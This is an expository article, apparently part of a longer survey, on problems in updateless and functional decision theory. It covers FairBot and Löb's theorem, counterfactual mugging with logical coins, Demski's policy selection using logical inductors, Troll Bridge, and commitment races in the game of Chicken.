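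FairBot meets both requirements. It cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, which *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving (2025)* derives from Löb's theorem. Let C be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If C is provable, each FairBot can prove that the other cooperates, and so cooperates itself. Peano arithmetic can therefore prove that if C is provable, C is true. By Löb's theorem, it can prove C. Neither player gains by switching to a program that defects, because FairBot would find no proof of cooperation and would defect too. According to Levine, researchers have formalised games of this kind in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs, and automated cooperation proofs for pairs of programs.

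FairBot is much less sensitive to irrelevant details than CliqueBot, but a game against it is still not extensional. A program that cooperates if Peano arithmetic is consistent does cooperate. FairBot can't prove this, so it defects and the program earns 0, while a program that always cooperates earns 2.

LaVictoire's argument also rules out a modal program that does as well as possible against every opponent. Suppose that FairBot is one opponent, and that another, ContraryBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other player defects. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used throughout, three simple programs earn:

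| Program | Against FairBot | Against ContraryBot |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Always defect | 1 | 3 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 |

The highest possible scores are 2 against FairBot and 3 against ContraryBot. To get both, a program would have to provably cooperate with FairBot and provably defect against ContraryBot, which no modal program can do, for the same reason as before. A modal program that earns 2 against FairBot can earn at most 1 against ContraryBot, and one that earns 3 against ContraryBot can earn at most 1 against FairBot.

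Few people would have any reason to write ContraryBot, so this matters more for the idea of an optimal program than for most actual games. If a designer expected to meet both FairBots and ContraryBots, the best choice would depend on how common each was. If more than two-thirds of opponents are FairBots and the rest are ContraryBots, FairBot has the highest average score of any modal program. Below that proportion, a program that always defects does better.

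## How much the agent may know when it scores policies

Modal UDT does better on extensional problems when it has stronger axioms, because it can prove more about what each action leads to. In other problems, an agent can do worse by knowing more before it scores its policies. A policy's score is an average over everything the agent considers possible before it observes anything, so it depends on the agent's beliefs at that point. These include beliefs about mathematics, which the agent can change just by thinking.

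### Counterfactual mugging

The original version of counterfactual mugging, in Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), has a prize of $10,000 instead of $1,000,000. The predictor asks for $100 if a fair coin lands tails, and pays the prize on heads if the agent would have paid on tails. The agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails, so it can't sign a contract in advance that penalises refusal.

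Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth $0, so policy selection favours paying. After tails, paying costs $100 and brings nothing in return, so causal and evidential agents that have updated on the coin both refuse. Paying is harder to accept than one-boxing with transparent boxes, where agents with the best policy usually leave with $1,000,000. Here, an agent that follows the best policy after tails is simply $100 poorer.

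In a symmetric version, the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other result. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 either way, and one that always refuses gains nothing. This makes paying easier to defend, but it removes the main objection to paying in the original, that the agent knows it will end up worse off.

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* discusses where the two probabilities of 1/2 in the calculation come from. If the agent's probability of heads is h, paying scores 10,000h − 100(1 − h), which is positive when h is above about 1%. An agent that was already almost certain of tails would refuse to pay even if it scored whole policies.

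A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a second being, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused the first. Suppose the agent will meet the second being with probability p and the first with probability 1 − p. Paying scores 4,950(1 − p) and refusing scores 10,000p, so paying is better if p is below about 33%. Once the first being appears, the agent has good evidence about which one it has met. But an agent that never updates has to use the p it started with, and the instruction to score policies in advance doesn't specify how early that starting point is.

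### Copies that know their roles

An agent also learns something when it finds out its role in a game, and this has led to the complaint that FDT does not endorse itself. Suppose someone copies an agent and randomly makes one copy a guard and the other an inmate. Each learns its role, and they play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, except that the guard always gets 1 more.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, each observation has its own node, so the guard and the inmate set different ones. Setting one need not change the other, so the guard treats the inmate's move as fixed and defects. The inmate does the same. The four possible policies score as follows:

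| As guard | As inmate | Guard gets | Inmate gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Defect | Defect | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

Before learning its role, the agent would want to commit to cooperating in both roles. It would therefore replace this version of FDT with something else. Soares and Fallenstein found the same fault in CDT. The objection is correct about the published formula but not about the version that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, in which the agent chooses a whole policy. That version's graph has one node for the policy, with arrows to both moves, so the agent picks the policy in the first row.

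*Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* gives another answer, for twins in a red room and a blue room. The twin in the red room supposes that its procedure returns "cooperate". Swapping "red" and "blue" throughout that computation gives the computation by which the other twin cooperates. This connects the twins' choices when their situations are mirror images. It wouldn't help Dai's labelled copies, who earn money only by choosing differently, so scoring whole policies is the more general solution.

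### When the coin is a digit of pi

An agent can plan for its role because it can list the roles it might observe. It is less clear how it should plan for a fact it could work out for itself.

Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging uses the 10,000th decimal digit of pi instead of a coin. It asks the agent for $100 if the digit is even. If the digit is odd, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on an even digit. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit can give each case a probability of one half, so paying again scores $4,950. But the digit is 8, so paying scores −$100 for an agent that works this out before scoring its policies. Both agents score their policies "before any observation", but they get different answers.

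The problem is also harder to state. With a coin, the predictor can run the agent's program on the input "tails". With a digit that is in fact odd, the predictor has to work out what the agent would do if it were even, and an agent that checks the digit will find that it is odd. If the predictor just runs the agent's program, an agent whose policy is to pay only if the digit is odd wins the $10,000 when it is odd and loses nothing when it is even. The predictor can prevent this by editing the program so that its calculation of the digit returns "even", but there may be many such edits, and they may give different predictions.

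Commenters on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) suggested that the predictor compare the lengths of proofs and use the shorter one. If an agent is programmed to pay when the digit is even, there is a short proof that it pays if the digit is even. Proving that it refuses if the digit is even requires first proving that the digit is odd, which takes a much longer proof. One commenter objected that this method would fail if someone found a very short proof of the digit's value.

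If the problem does make sense, the agent has to decide whether to pay once it knows the digit. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that an agent betting on digits of pi seems forced to keep an unchanging "logical prior". It would have to keep paying even when the digit seemed as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. Such a prior would break the ordinary rules of probability, which require anyone certain of the axioms of arithmetic to be certain of everything that follows from them.

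A defender of paying can reply that a coin in a deterministic world could not have landed differently either, and Nesov asked readers to assume such a coin. From the agent's point of view, both cases involve a fact it once didn't know. The remaining difference is that an agent can avoid looking at a coin but may need the arithmetic for something else.

Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* describes an agent that wants only paperclips and finds that the millionth digit of pi is odd. Because it is odd, a predictor has given the agent control of a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, an agent that wants only staples would have controlled a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. The staple agent now asks for control, because both agents would have agreed to swap before they knew the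 digit. At even odds, swapping is worth half of 10²⁰ paperclips to the paperclip agent, and keeping control is worth half of 10¹⁰. But now that the paperclip agent knows the digit is odd, swapping would leave it with no paperclips.

### An agent that can simulate its predictor

Too much calculation can also spoil Newcomb's problem. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* discusses a case described by Gary Drescher, which goes as follows:

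1. The predictor has little computing time, but it can prove general facts about how the agent's program reasons.
2. The agent has more computing time, so it runs the predictor's program and learns what the prediction is.
3. The agent now knows what is in the opaque box. The contents are the same under every policy it considers, so taking both boxes scores $1,000 more.
4. The predictor can prove that the agent will reason this way, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

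The agent gets $1,000. A slower agent that couldn't finish the simulation would still treat the prediction as depending on its policy, so it would take one box and get $1,000,000. The faster agent is in much the same position as one that sees what is in transparent boxes and updates on it, except that it calculated the contents.

FDT doesn't readily resolve this, because the result of a simulation is a calculation rather than an observation, and FDT doesn't specify which calculations the agent should set aside.

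### Choosing a policy with early beliefs

The agent could avoid the problem by choosing its policy before running the simulation. Abram Demski turns this idea into an algorithm in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017).

The algorithm needs beliefs about mathematics that improve over time. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) opens with the question of what the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is. Nobody can calculate it on the spot, but giving each of the ten digits a 10% chance is reasonable. A *logical inductor* is an algorithm that assigns probabilities like these to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes longer. It works like a market in which programs bet on the statements, and it sets prices so that no program from a large class can make unlimited money.

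Demski's agent uses the inductor twice:

1. Let n be the latest stage the agent can run the inductor to. The agent picks a much earlier stage, f(n). One possibility is log n, which is about 14 if n is a million.
2. It lists some possible policies. Each is a program that takes the inductor's beliefs at stage n and returns an action.
3. It runs the inductor to stage f(n) and uses the beliefs at that stage to estimate the expected utility conditional on adopting each policy. It adopts the policy with the highest estimate, apart from occasionally exploring by picking one at random.
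4. It runs the inductor to stage n, gives the resulting beliefs to the policy, and takes the action the policy returns.

The agent can still use everything it learns by stage n, but only as its earlier beliefs recommended. In the mathematical version of counterfactual mugging, the agent pays if it can't calculate the digit by stage f(n). It knows the digit by stage n, but by then it has already adopted a policy of paying.

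The agent does well in the case with the simulated predictor if the predictor's stage comes between the agent's two stages. At stage f(n), the agent doesn't yet know the prediction, so it expects the predictor to fill the box if it adopts a policy of one-boxing. The predictor has enough time to work out which policy the agent adopted, and fills the box. If the predictor requires only 95% confidence that the agent will one-box, the agent can adopt a policy of one-boxing slightly more than 95% of the time. With the usual prizes, this is worth almost $50 more than always one-boxing.

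Demski finds that the method also handles the five-and-ten problem, because the agent eventually learns through exploration what happens when it takes the $10. The agent also refuses evidential blackmail, because its early beliefs assign the scandal the same probability under either policy.

### How early the choice should be

Demski calls the method "a dirty trick" and says it provides no insight into the underlying problem. His results describe what the agent does as n grows without limit, and they depend on a good choice of f. The inductor's beliefs may be absurd if the early stage comes too soon, but if it comes too late, the agent already knows the facts it would have done better to ignore.

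An agent may have to choose its policy before it knows that it exists. Suppose its creator examined its code and ran it only because it would predictably plant flowers. Planting is bad for the agent, but not as bad as never existing. The method favours planting only if the agent chooses its policy before learning that it exists. The agent cannot do this if its designer gives it sensory data or axioms about itself from the start.

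In another problem, Troll Bridge, Demski thinks no choice of f would help. Staying on one side of a bridge is worth 5 and crossing is worth 10, but a troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses because it is exploring, which makes crossing worth 0. His sketch of a proof is similar to the one for the five-and-ten problem:

1. Suppose there is a proof, short enough to find by stage f(n), that crossing leads to 0.
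2. The agent would then adopt a policy of staying, and would cross only when exploring.
3. The troll would destroy the bridge whenever the agent crossed, so crossing would in fact lead to 0.
4. So if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it is provable.

The agent eventually finds the proof and stops crossing except to explore. A slower-growing f only delays this. Demski had not checked the proof in detail. Christiano doubted it and suggested looking at what happens when a program with 90% of the market's initial wealth bets on crossing. Demski expected that program to lose its money once the proof appeared, but agreed that someone should check.

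In the comments, Richard Ngo asked whether an even earlier stage could choose the early stage. Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on these questions, replied that extra stages give more protection against learning too much but leave the first choice to even less sensible beliefs. He thinks the general problem is unsolvable, because an agent can't tell which information to ignore unless it has already thought about that information or happens to start with the right beliefs.

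Demski's view of counterfactuals supports the same conclusion. An outsider can see what would happen if a different agent faced the problem, but an agent inside the problem cannot. It can recover something similar by going back to an earlier stage of its beliefs. But each stage gives a different version of the problem, and Demski sees nothing that makes one version the correct one. Once the agent adopts a policy, it is also locked into it. The policy may include considering whether another would be better, but nothing guarantees this.

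### Committing before thinking

The choice of stage matters more when several agents try to anticipate each other. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski concludes that UDT lacks the concepts needed for coordination between agents, and links this to its difficulties with logical uncertainty. Soto develops a similar criticism in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), which responds to the idea that superintelligent AI systems would avoid conflict by being updateless.

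His main example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose the payoffs are:

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Go straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A driver who waits to learn what the other has committed to will swerve if the other has committed to going straight. An opponent who foresees this has a reason to commit, so the driver might commit first, before learning anything. If it thinks the other will swerve with probability s, committing to go straight scores 11s − 10, while swerving scores −1. Committing is better if s is above about 82%. If two drivers each start out 90% confident that the other will swerve, both will commit and they will crash.

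Soto sees a trade-off that no decision theory can remove. An agent that lets its choice depend on what it learns can respond well to others, but they can exploit that dependence. An agent that ignores what it learns keeps its bargaining power, but it relies on beliefs it formed when it knew little. Just thinking about the opponent counts as learning, because it can reveal what the opponent will do. The agent also can't learn everything first and then decide what to use, because that decision would depend on what it had learned.

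Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information. It responds to new information in the way its past self would have wanted, so learning can't make it act against its own plans. Soto agrees, and says that the agent has to decide in advance which information may affect its actions, not which information to look at. Yudkowsky's reply is right judged by the agent's starting beliefs, because under those beliefs no other way of using information has a higher expected utility. But the reply doesn't help if those beliefs are wrong, as in the example, where both drivers crashed after choosing the best policy according to their beliefs.

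A commenter suggested that agents could make bullying unprofitable. Suppose a driver first offers to let a coin decide who swerves, which is worth 0 on average to each. If the other driver has committed to going straight, the first also goes straight with probability r. The bully then expects 1 − 11r, which is worse than the coin toss if r is above about 9%. Carrying out the threat at that level lowers the first driver's own expected payoff from −1 to about −1.8. The threat prevents bullying only if the other driver foresees it before committing. Soto adds that the other driver may have a different idea of what is fair, and may punish anyone who doesn't share it.

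In the strongest reply, another commenter proposed that agents should update on their calculations but not on their observations. Such agents would never have a reason to avoid thinking, which should keep races to commit within reasonable limits, and they would still do well in the more common problems like Newcomb's. The commenter accepts that they would lose out in other cases. They would refuse to pay in the mathematical version of counterfactual mugging, which the commenter expects to be rare, and they would take both boxes after simulating their predictor unless they had committed beforehand to taking only one.

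Soto questions whether there is a sharp line between calculation and observation, though he allows that this may not matter in practice. He is more worried that other agents would not follow the same rule and would gain an advantage by committing early. Still, he thinks most deliberation is probably safe, and that knowing how real agents tend to reason could greatly reduce the problem.
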